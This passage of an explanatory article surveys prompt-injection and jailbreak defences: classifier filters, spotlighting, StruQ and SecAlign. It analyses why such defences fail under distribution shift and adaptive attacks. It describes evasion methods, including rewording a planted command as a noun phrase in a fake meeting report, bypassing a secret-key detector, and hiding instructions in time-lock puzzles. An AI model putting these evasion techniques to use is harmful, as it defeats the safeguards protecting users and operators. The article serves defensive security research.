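# Adaptive attacks on prompt defences trained on a fixed set of attacks, and why such defences fail under distribution shift

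## What is a prompt defence, and what does it learn from a fixed set of attacks?

A prompt defence is any measure meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections, two kinds of attack that work through the text a large language model reads. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in content the model will read, such as an email or web page, to make it do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked.

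Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the documents that the request calls for as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell instructions from data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt injections from jailbreaks by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves a trusted model provider and an untrusted user, while an injection involves a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted source of data. In one of the paper's examples, a program has a model score job applications, and an applicant adds a line in tiny type telling the model to give full marks. Safety training against dangerous content doesn't catch this line because nothing in it is harmful in itself. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) makes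 the same point with a request for a bank transfer, which is ordinary when the user types it but an attack when it appears inside a document.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this difference in who controls the input determines whether refusing is enough. In a jailbreak, the request itself is harmful, so the developer only wants the model to refuse it. In an injection, the request is legitimate, and the planted instruction sits among data the model needs to fulfil it. Suppose a user asks an agent, a model that works in steps by calling tools such as a mail program or a banking interface, to pay a bill. If the agent halts at the first suspicious sentence, the attacker gets no money, but the bill goes unpaid. Anyone able to plant text could then stop the agent's work at will. A defence against injection therefore has to get the model to ignore the planted instruction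 and keep using the text around it.

### Where a defence can act

The simplest defence is to change the wording around untrusted text. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, marks that text so that the model can tell where it came from. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document, datamarking puts one between all its words, and encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read. The developer explains the marking to the model and tells it not to obey anything in the marked text. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, datamarking cut the share of successful attacks in a summarising task from about 50% to about 3%. Encoding cut it to zero but made that model much worse at ordinary tasks. Spotlighting involves no training, but a fixed set of attacks still shaped it, because Hines and colleagues compared the variants on 1,000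 generated documents that all contained variations of one simple attack, a demand that the model reply with one keyword.

A prompt filter is a separate classifier that labels text as an attack or as harmless before the model acts on it. Filters appeal to developers because they don't require changes to the main model. Meta introduced one, PromptGuard, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger guard system that Meta runs in production and that includes PromptGuard's second version.

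*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injections by testing whether untrusted text diverts a second model from a simple task. The second model is told to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, and then receives the untrusted text. If it does not return the key, something in the text has probably diverted it, and the system raises a flag. Liu and colleagues fine-tune this second model to be easier to hijack than a normal one, which makes the detector more sensitive. Their training alternates between optimising injections that evade the detector while still misleading the main model, and updating the detector on those injections. DataSentinel therefore does not learn from a fixed set of attacks, though its training attacks all come from one kind of optimiser. It is known to work less well when the injected task is the same as the user's own, such as when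 an attacker alters a message so that a spam check returns the wrong verdict, because the detector then has no foreign instruction to follow.

Finally, a developer can train the model itself. StruQ uses reserved markers to separate instructions and data into two channels, and a front end strips those markers out of any untrusted text. StruQ then fine-tunes the model to obey only the instruction channel. Chen and colleagues leave half of the training examples clean. They append an instruction from another example to a quarter of the examples. In the last quarter, they add a fake answer to make the user's task look finished, followed by a new instruction. Examples with no data portion stay clean because there is nowhere to inject anything. Training raises the probability of the correct output, which is always the answer to the original instruction.

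SecAlign, from an overlapping team, adds the wrong answer to the lesson. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, build triples of an injected input *x*, the answer *y₊* to the user's instruction and the answer *y₋* to the injected one, and minimise

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before this training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model favours the right answer over the wrong one by a wider margin than it did at the start. The training attacks are crude, with 90% appending another instruction and 10% using the fake-answer template. Chen and colleagues wrote them all before training began because one optimised attack took over half an hour to compute, too long to repeat across a training set. Training on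 crude templates can still help against other kinds of attack. The strongest optimised attacks they tried succeeded 1% and 8% of the time against SecAlign on two models, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ.

Some researchers instead fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, so that untrusted text cannot change what it does next. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) count such designs as a fifth kind of defence but test only the other four, because they argue that a reliable comparison needs tasks in which security and utility both depend on untrusted text. The paper presents a defence called RETA and has the same four authors as PIPETTE.

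### From labelled examples to a threshold

Filters are the clearest example of learning from a fixed set of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined several in *The Attacker Moves Second* and found that all those whose workings were public were made by fine-tuning a small text model of the BERT family on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. PIGuard is the best documented of them. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) lists the filter's training data source by source, and *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the same filter under its current name.

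The set holds 76,755 labelled texts, of which 61,089 are harmless and 15,666 are attacks. Almost a third of the attacks, 5,000, come from HackAPrompt, a public contest in which people competed to hijack a model. Another 3,316 come from a research dataset called TaskTracker, 2,496 from a public injection dataset, and most of the rest from smaller collections, several of them jailbreaks. StruQ contributes 20 examples. Li and Liu noticed that attacks inside formats such as spreadsheets were scarce, so they had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more in 17 formats. Other filters' training attacks also usually come from public datasets, templates and generated prompts, and Meta adds attacks found by red-teaming earlier versions of its filter (attacking them to find their weaknesses). The mix of attacks in a filter's training set, with their relative frequencies, is its training attack distribution.

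Developers must also decide what counts as an attack. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a text is malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. Meta dropped an "injection" label after finding it too broad to be useful. A planted request that doesn't mention earlier instructions may fall outside this definition.

Training starts from a general-purpose language model, DeBERTaV3-base in PIGuard's case. The model reads a text and returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the text is an attack. A loss function then turns the gap between score and label into a number. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: an attack that scores 0.9 costs about 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 costs about 2.3. An optimiser adjusts the model's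 weights, a small batch of texts at a time, to bring down

average error = (loss on text 1 + loss on text 2 + … + loss on text *n*) / *n*

and Li and Liu pass through the whole set three times.

That average determines much of what a filter does later. Each text counts once, so the HackAPrompt examples together have 45 times the weight of the 111 examples that PIGuard took from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections against tool-using agents. An attack strategy (the way an attack gets the model to comply, as distinct from its wording and goal) has no weight if no example contains it, so the filter could miss every attack that uses it without changing the average error.

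The average also doesn't depend on how the filter separates the two classes, whether by what a text is trying to do or by words that happen to be more common in attacks. Li and Liu tested whether filters rely on such words, using 339 harmless sentences built around them. The first PromptGuard classified three of them as harmless. For PIGuard, Li and Liu ran the trained filter on each token in its vocabulary separately (a token is a word or a piece of one) and noted which ones it called attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing those tokens, and retrained the filter from scratch with these sentences included. PIGuard then passed 87% of the 339 test sentences. A small change in the training data can shift the balance between detecting attacks and passing harmless text. Before that retraining, adding the 435 generated attacks, under 3% of the attack examples, had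 raised detection on Li and Liu's test attacks from 70% to 76% but cut the pass rate on the harmless sentences from 75% to 64%.

The developer has to choose a threshold score above which the system blocks a text. In the documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and an open demand to drop earlier instructions scores 1.000, so almost any threshold separates them. The choice matters for texts that score in between. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the filter flags. *PIGuard onnx*, a third party's repackaging of the PIGuard filter, recommends blocking at 0.9 because the default of 0.5 stops too much harmless text.

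Meta's comparison of two versions of its PromptGuard shows how much this choice matters. The test used a private set of jailbreaks from datasets not used in training. Given a random attack and a random harmless text, the first version scored the attack higher 98.7% of the time, and the second 99.8%. The gap was much larger when the threshold was set to allow 1% false positives, where the first version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the second 97.5%.

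The threshold is also fitted to data. For *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, an adaptation of Meta's filter, the developer chose a threshold of 0.9808 to keep false positives at or below 2% on development data, and warns that the rate may be higher on other kinds of text. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives later, and it affects harmless text as well as attacks.

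### What the measures count

Researchers judge a whole defended system by four rates. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the system still completes the user's task. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes when there is no attack. The false positive rate applies only when something flags text. The invented counts below compare an undefended agent with one that halts whenever a filter raises an alarm.

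| What one counts | Out of | No defence | Halts on alarm | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked cases where the attacker's goal is achieved | 200 | 90 (45%) | 4 (2%) | ASR |
| Attacked cases where the user's task is completed | 200 | 120 (60%) | 30 (15%) | Utility under attack |
| Clean cases where the user's task is completed | 100 | 80 (80%) | 74 (74%) | Benign utility |
| Harmless texts that the filter flags | 1,000 | none | 50 (5%) | False positive rate |

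The halting agent looks excellent on ASR alone, but it abandons most of its users' tasks when attacked. ASR and utility under attack need not add up to 100%. The undefended agent's counts of 90 and 120 total 210 across 200 cases, so in at least ten cases it served both the attacker and the user. False positives also accumulate. If an agent reads twenty harmless texts during one task, and each has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

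A filter's miss rate, which Liu and colleagues call the false negative rate, differs from ASR because a text can get past the filter and still fail to affect the model behind it. The meaning of "success" also varies between papers. For StruQ it meant that the model printed a set phrase, and for Spotlighting that it returned a keyword. Hines and colleagues found absolute ASRs hard to interpret and preferred relative differences.

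Agent benchmarks define success by what the agent does. AgentDojo simulates agent work in four settings (Slack, banking, an office workspace and travel) and has a checker for each user task and each injected task. InjecAgent evaluates its own tasks in a similar way. PIGuard's training set includes InjecAgent examples, so testing PIGuard on InjecAgent does not cleanly measure how it handles attacks from other sources.

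### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that the attacker writes in advance and does not revise in response to the defence. AgentDojo's built-in attacks and most attacks in public datasets are static. Static tests need few resources and are repeatable, but many defences with reported attack success rates near zero later failed against adaptive attacks.

"Adaptive" has two meanings, which PIPETTE, by He and colleagues, traces to two research communities. In machine learning, an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. PIPETTE calls this "defense-adaptive". In computer security, an adaptive attacker keeps interacting with the target and refines the attack based on the target's responses, which PIPETTE calls "iterative-adaptive". An attacker can be both.

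StruQ's evaluation includes both an attack based on knowledge of the defence and one based on automated search. The defence's front end strips out reserved markers, so Chen and colleagues wrote nine kinds of near-miss marker that would get past it. The best of these succeeded in 1% of cases. They also ran Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which another language model repeatedly rewrites an attack based on the target's replies. TAP succeeded in 9% of cases on one model and 36% on the other, although other researchers had designed it for jailbreaks rather than for StruQ. The search did better here than the attacks written with knowledge of the defence, but a team attacking its own system by hand may not be the most inventive opponent.

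Attackers also differ in what they can see, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how small changes to the input would shift the output. An attacker with less access can only submit inputs, but sees the scores behind each output. An attacker with the least access sees only the final text or label. Separately, researchers tend to follow an old rule of cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the defence's design. In the RETA paper, He and colleagues give the attacker every technical detail except secret credentials. Liu and colleagues give the attacker even the weights of DataSentinel's detector, and withhold only the key.

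The remaining limit is the query budget, the number of attempts an attacker can make on the defended system. TAP and similar searches can need hundreds of agent runs for a single task. For RETA, He and colleagues measured static attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have cost too much. They describe those 40 as a vulnerable subset and rebuilt it for each model, so some of the gap between static and adaptive attack success rates in their results may come from the choice of cases.

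## Why does a filter that stops known attacks miss new ones?

Training lowers a filter's average error on the texts in its training set. The developer wants low error on future texts too, and statistical learning theory expresses this as an expected error. For a filter f, a text x with its label y (attack or harmless) and a loss ℓ, it is

R(f, P) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~P [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

where P is the distribution that the texts come from and E is the average over it. If the training set is a large and fair sample from P, and the filter hasn't simply memorised it, the training average will be close to this expected error. That holds only for new texts from the same P.

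A strategy that makes up a share p of the attacks in P can add at most p to the filter's miss rate. If the strategy accounts for one attack in a thousand, missing every instance raises the miss rate by only 0.1 percentage points. If the strategy is absent from the training set, the filter's response to it depends on other factors, such as what the underlying language model learned from general text before it was trained as a filter. These factors may well push the filter towards the right answer, but the developer can't tell from the training error whether they do.

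Suppose that every attack in a training set is phrased as a command and none of the harmless texts are. A filter could fit this data by learning to block text meant to divert the model from the user's task, or by learning to block all commands. Neither rule makes mistakes on the training set, so the developer can't tell from the loss which one the filter has learned. If it has learned to block commands, it will miss a planted instruction phrased as a statement of fact and block a harmless recipe, because recipes are written as commands.

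*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such shortcuts in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. In its account, training can settle on a surface feature when that feature carries much more information about the label than the text's intent does. Taken literally, this condition cannot hold if the labels follow intent, because intent then determines the label and no other feature can carry more information about it. But a model could still learn the shortcut if a surface feature predicts the label nearly as well as intent and is easier to pick up. Attack collections contain several such features, including particular strings, a narrow range of topics, and the injection's position in the prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) adds signs of which dataset a text came from. Li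 and colleagues tested for these shortcuts with harmless inputs that defended models wrongly reject. It is reasonable to infer that a model relying on such a feature would also miss attacks that lack it, but that needs separate evidence.

### The filter as a decision on features

In the RETA paper, He and colleagues write a defence as a decision δ(o) on an observation o, the text that an agent gets back from a tool. The value 1 means block and 0 means accept. The decision depends on o only through a set of features φ(o), which might be its words, its structure, an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text) or the behaviour that it causes in a test model. For a filter that computes a score g and has a threshold t,

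δ(o) = 1 if g(φ(o)) > t, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker wants the agent to forward a confidential report. The filter stops this attacker only if it blocks every text that would make the agent do so, but its training included only the texts of this kind that the developer had collected. The attacker can start from a blocked text and change the features that raise its score, while keeping whatever makes the agent forward the report. If any such change gets the text past the filter, the attack succeeds.

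He and colleagues describe an attack that an automated search found. The filters had been trained on attacks that mostly gave commands, so the search turned the command into a noun phrase inside what looked like a meeting report. The text no longer contained a command, but the agent could still work out what to do. The same explanation applies to DataSentinel, which detects attacks by checking whether a second model still returns a secret key. There φ is the second model's behaviour, and the search found an attack that left this behaviour intact and added the attacker's task after it. Each example shows that a gap exists, but tests against deployed defences are needed to measure how often attackers find one.

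Even a perfect filter would decide on features of its input, but a filter becomes vulnerable when the attacker can easily change those features without giving up the goal. He and colleagues also object that these defences don't check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. For example, an invoice might contain a line requesting payment to a certain account. The agent should act on that line if the user told it to pay the invoice, but if the user only asked for a summary, acting on it would be a hijacking. A filter that receives only the invoice computes the same features in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, however much text it trained on. RETA therefore has the agent check its actions against the user's task.

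### When the rule is in the model's weights

StruQ and SecAlign have no separate filter, because they train the main model to ignore injections. He and colleagues argue that the same kind of pattern rule is still there, "compiled into the weights". The training objective supports part of this. In the PIPETTE paper, He and colleagues write the loss for this sort of fine-tuning as

L(θ) = − E₍ᵤ,ᵥ,d₎~D [ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | H′ₜ) ]

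D is the set of training attacks, each consisting of a user task u, an injected task v and the injected text d. H′ₜ is the agent's full context at step t, including the injection, and aₜ is the action the original model took at that step without the injection. Training makes the model π_θ more likely to act as though the injection weren't there. The training objective is again an average over collected attacks, so injections unlike any in D don't contribute to it.

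Unlike a filter that reads documents in isolation, a hardened model has the user's task in its context, so it could learn to compare each planted instruction with that task. But if a simpler rule fits the training examples equally well, the model can reach the same loss without making that comparison. One such rule is to ignore whatever instruction comes last, and Li and colleagues found that models trained with StruQ or SecAlign often refused the second of two harmless questions.

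An attack on a filtered model has to get past the filter and then hijack the model, and a disguise heavy enough to get past the filter may stop the attack from working on the model. If the model is hardened and has no filter, the attacker only has to hijack it. There is then no fixed threshold to pass, so the attacker tries to raise the probability that the model will comply.

SecAlign's training on crude templates also helped against optimised attacks that looked quite different. So although the feature account explains how a defence can fail outside its training attacks, it doesn't predict how often that will happen.

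### Ordinary and adversarial shift

New inputs can differ from the training set for two reasons. In ordinary shift, the inputs change independently of the filter, as when a company starts using it on documents in another language or researchers publish a new collection of jailbreaks. In adversarial shift, the attacker selects inputs because they get past this particular filter.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain why the difference matters in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They were writing mainly about image classifiers, but the argument doesn't depend on images. Any procedure for making attacks that ignores the defender's model defines a fixed distribution, Q, however strange the attacks look. The defender's expected error is R(f, Q), the earlier formula with Q in place of P. The defender can collect samples from Q, measure the error and train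 on them. This includes attacks optimised against another company's filter, provided that the attacker doesn't then pick out the ones that work on the defender's.

If the procedure does depend on the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to sample. Retraining changes the filter, and the changed filter changes which attacks the attacker selects. The relevant quantity now contains a maximum:

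worst-case success = E_c [ max over a in A(c) of s(f, a, c) ]

Here c is a case, meaning a user task paired with an attacker's goal, and A(c) is the set of attacks available to the attacker in that case. s is 1 if attack a achieves the goal against defence f, and 0 otherwise. The formula still averages over cases, but within each case it counts only the best available attack. The best attack succeeds at least as often as a random draw from A(c), and can succeed far more often, so a low average success rate over attacks doesn't limit how high the formula's value can be. Gilmer and colleagues cite an extreme example from earlier work on an artificial dataset, where a model misclassified fewer than one in a hundred million ordinary test inputs but an adversary could still reliably find errors.

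Nobody can try every attack in A(c), so researchers report the best result they found. In the PIPETTE paper, He and colleagues define "worst-case ASR" as the highest success rate among three attacks. This is a sensible summary, but it can understate the worst case in the formula for two reasons. A fourth attack might do better, and different attacks might succeed on different cases. If each of three attacks succeeds on 10% of cases and no two succeed on the same case, the highest rate is 10%, although at least one attack succeeds on 30% of cases. Weak searches have misled researchers before. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences for image classifiers that later attacks showed to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

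The selection needn't take much skill. Gilmer and colleagues describe a phone app that recognised hot dogs, whose users amused themselves by finding pictures that fooled it. These users had no access to the model and presumably no special knowledge of machine learning. The team also drew random lines across images of handwritten digits. The classifier they tested was then the best defended against small changes to an image, yet the median number of tries before it made an error was six. With prompt attacks, adversarial shift could also arise when many people try things and share what works, even if none of them studies the filter.

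Testing a filter on attacks from a source that the developer kept out of training is useful, but it measures only how well the filter handles ordinary distribution shift. Fomin, who recommends such tests, says that a classifier can do well on them and still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a filter blocks 99% of attacks that use strategies familiar from its training, and 40% of those that use unfamiliar ones. A developer tests it on a set in which 1% of the attacks are unfamiliar. The share that gets through is

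0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60% = 0.99% + 0.60% = 1.59%

and the developer reports that the filter stops more than 98% of attacks. An attacker who uses only unfamiliar strategies gets through 60% of the time. With three independent tries, the chance that the filter blocks all of them is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one gets through 93.6% of the time. The filter is the same in both calculations, and only the mix of attacks and the number of tries have changed.

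The average can also rank the worse of two filters higher. The table adds a filter that is somewhat worse on familiar attacks and much better on unfamiliar ones.

| | 99% / 40% filter | 95% / 80% filter |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar attacks that get through | 1% | 5% |
| Unfamiliar attacks that get through | 60% | 20% |
| Test set with 1% unfamiliar attacks | 1.59% | 5.15% |
| Attacker using only unfamiliar attacks, one try | 60% | 20% |
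| The same attacker, three independent tries | 93.6% | 48.8% |

On the test set, the 95% / 80% filter lets through more than three times as many attacks as the other filter. But it becomes the better choice once unfamiliar attacks make up more than about 9% of the mix, and it is much better against an attacker who chooses the mix.

The figure of 93.6% assumes that the tries are independent. Most filters give the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked attack gains nothing, and three rewordings of one strategy may also fail together. Some goals may be harder to disguise than others, and any such variation lowers the figure. For example, if the chance of getting through is 90% for half of the attacker's goals and 30% for the other half, the average is still 60%, but at least one of three tries succeeds only 82.8% of the time.

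An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try, and one who finds a text that works can send it to a thousand other users of the same filter. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues in a dissenting passage that for security it usually matters little how much of the space of possible inputs the errors fill, and matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it. A realistic calculation would also include the chance that the main model ignores an attack that gets past the filter, and the chance that the operator notices a run of failed attempts and cuts the attacker off.

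### When a filter should generalise

A filter can still catch attack strategies that nobody has invented yet if it relies on a feature that every text in W has, that harmless texts rarely have, and that the attacker can't remove without ruining the attack.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for "conserved" features in malicious PDF files, meaning features that break the malware if changed alone. One of their detectors used about 6,000 features of a file's structure, of which eight were conserved. Ordinary training doesn't favour conserved features, because the features that best separate malicious files from harmless ones are often signs of the attacker's laziness, such as a missing author's name, which an attacker can easily fix. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical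 method to choose eight features, only three were conserved, and the detector was easy to evade.

In their retraining experiments, the original detector withstood EvadeML, a program that rewrites malicious files until they evade detection, on 16% of the test files. Retraining on EvadeML's own output raised this to 96%, but most detectors retrained this way had no resistance to MalGAN, another attack generator. The team also trained detectors against simulated attacks that could alter any feature except the conserved ones. The first detector then withstood EvadeML on 87% of the files, less than the 96% from retraining on EvadeML's output, but all the detectors trained against simulated attacks stopped MalGAN completely. Conserved features weren't sufficient by themselves, because one attack exploited a flaw in how a detector read its files and always got past the version that used only those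 features.

Prompt injection has fewer obvious features that an attacker must keep, because language allows so many ways of saying the same thing. A planted request for a payment has to include a destination for the money, but every honest invoice includes one too, so its presence doesn't identify an attack. Jailbreaks may be a little easier to filter in this respect because the forbidden subject has to come up in some form, though the user can encode it or spread it over several messages.

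Intent is the most attractive candidate. *PromptSleuth* (2025) proposes detecting injections by the change of task they attempt, which stays the same when the wording changes. A larger language model can plausibly judge this better than a small classifier. But it has to infer the intent from text the attacker wrote, and the attacker can look for wordings that mislead it. A model's judgement can also vary with its instructions. Fomin had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether texts contained attacks, using four versions of the instructions. Depending on the version, it caught between 11% and 93% of the planted injections, and the version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts. Llama-3.1-8B is small by current standards, and a stronger model may well be more consistent.

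A filter that generalises imperfectly can still be worth having. Gilmer and colleagues note that a faulty malware classifier may be useful if the features it relies on are expensive for attackers to alter. Its usefulness then depends on whether evasion costs more than the attack would earn.

### Why failure is not a theorem

Two mathematical results are sometimes easy to read as proof that no filter can work. Both are narrower than that.

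Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter exists. In their main construction, the attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it or tell the prompt from a harmless one.

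The proof assumes that secure puzzles of this kind exist and that the filter is much faster than the model. It also applies to models that Ball and colleagues constructed for the purpose, which they concede may behave in contrived ways. A given commercial model could therefore still have a good filter. But the result does identify a real source of weakness in the gap in ability between the two systems. A small filter may fail to decode a text that a much larger model reads easily. The theorem wouldn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but most developers want to avoid that expense.

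Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. They give each prompt a harm score and count it as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. Their theorem is that a wrapper can't have all three of the following properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
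- It makes every prompt safe.

The proof assumes that the score varies smoothly, that some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected (not split into separate pieces). Then some prompt scores exactly τ and has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The wrapper leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so it must leave this one unchanged too, because the wrapper is continuous. But only prompts that score below τ count as safe, so the wrapper has let through a prompt that doesn't count as safe.

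Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory by computer, so the doubt is about how well its assumptions fit real defences. The theory shows only that a borderline prompt gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts do too, they must also assume that the harm score rises steeply enough nearby. An ordinary filter doesn't meet the continuity assumption, because it accepts a text just below its threshold and rejects one just above it. Bhatt and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't cover classifiers that reject inputs, safety training or changes to the model's architecture. Their version for finite sets of prompts doesn't need continuity, but it shows only that a wrapper that makes everything safe must sometimes turn different prompts into the same one. A system that answers every attack with the same refusal does this on purpose.

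A filter can stop every injection by blocking everything, but it is harder to stop them all and keep the agent useful. For some narrow jobs, a developer can do both. If an agent needs only a due date from a document, the developer can reject any text that doesn't have the form of a date. An attacker could still supply a false date, but could not fit an instruction to forward someone's email into that format.

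## How much does detection fall when the attacks come from another source?

Researchers can test how much a filter depends on the attacks it was trained on by running it on attacks that someone else wrote for another purpose. Nobody adapted these attacks to the filter, so the test measures only ordinary distribution shift.

Developers usually shuffle one pool of examples, train a filter on most of it and test on the rest, so the test data closely resembles the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) compared this random split with a stricter one, using 5,441 synthetic prompts. On the random split, the filter classified every test prompt correctly, but 70% of those prompts opened with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The stricter split kept three kinds of attack out of training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks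 in languages other than English. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, on a test set where labelling every prompt an attack would have scored 66%. The filter still caught every attack of the kinds it had trained on, but only 18% of the encoded ones. Neither training on more examples of the familiar kinds nor using a larger model made a consistent difference.

### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin ran a stricter test on a much larger scale, using leave-one-dataset-out testing. In this method, the researcher trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every dataset. The researcher then compares the results with those from an ordinary random split.

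Fomin pooled 18 public datasets containing a total of 105,000 texts, just under half of them malicious. The attacks included jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content, attempts to extract a password, and injections hidden in emails, code and tool outputs. The harmless texts included the Enron company's emails and everyday requests to chatbots. The classifiers were linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads a text.

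On a random split, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored a random attack higher than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. With leave-one-dataset-out testing, this fell to 91.2%, so the probe ranked pairs in the wrong order 22 times as often. Probes on three other models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a separate comparison for each. The two accuracy columns below use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

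| Dataset | Contents | Same dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

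The shift affects harmless text too. In the Enron row, false alarms on emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. How far detection falls is hard to predict. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, although both had scored almost perfectly on a random split.

The probes seem to have learned to recognise which dataset a text came from, rather than whether it was malicious. Eleven of the datasets are either all malicious or all harmless, so a classifier can label their texts correctly just by recognising the source. A second classifier, using the same internal numbers, identified the right dataset 89% of the time. Fomin also broke the numbers down into more interpretable features and looked at the 50 with the most weight. For 14 of them, leaving out a single dataset removed at least half of the weight or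 reversed its sign, which suggests that their usefulness depended on that dataset.

This doesn't prove that such features cause the drop, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Disabling all 14 changed the overall result by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their data sources also failed to close the gap. One method removed the directions in the model's activations that best identified the dataset, which made accuracy slightly worse. Information about a text's source seems to overlap with information about its intent, so removing one damages the other.

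Some of the drop may instead come from differences in what the datasets label "malicious". Fomin tested this by leaving out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71% to 45% when no other dataset of such requests remained in training, because nothing else in the training data labelled them malicious. Accuracy on injections, though, was almost the same whether all three injection datasets were left out together (61.6%) or one at a time (62.3%). Training on two of the injection datasets apparently did little to help the probes detect injections in the third.

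### Released filters on an agent's data

Fomin trained those probes for the experiment, but developers usually choose a finished filter by its published scores. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tests whether such scores carry over, using fifteen released filters and three benchmarks. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and programming answers. AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, supply the outputs of an agent's tools. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task to collect harmless outputs, then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labelled any output that changed as injected.

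The table gives the share of injected texts that some of the filters caught when Liu set the threshold to allow 1% false positives on each benchmark.

| Filter | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

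A developer who chose by BIPIA scores would have picked PIGuard, which is nearly useless on AgentDojo at this threshold. Across all the filters, the ranking on BIPIA had almost no relation to the ranking on AgentDojo (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order). Even the rankings on the two agent benchmarks were only weakly correlated, at 0.28. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found that the best detector changed with the test set.

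PIGuard's training data explain much of its result. They include 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its BIPIA score partly reflects material it was trained on. They also include 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with instructions from its training data and 55.8% of the cases with other instructions. Training on an attack's wording therefore gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was different, though the comparison is rough because only nine instructions were new.

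A detector can score low on BIPIA without failing to generalise, because many of the benchmark's planted instructions ask for something innocuous, such as answering in another format. Meta's narrow definition of an attack for Prompt Guard 2 may exclude such instructions.

### Why testers fix the threshold first

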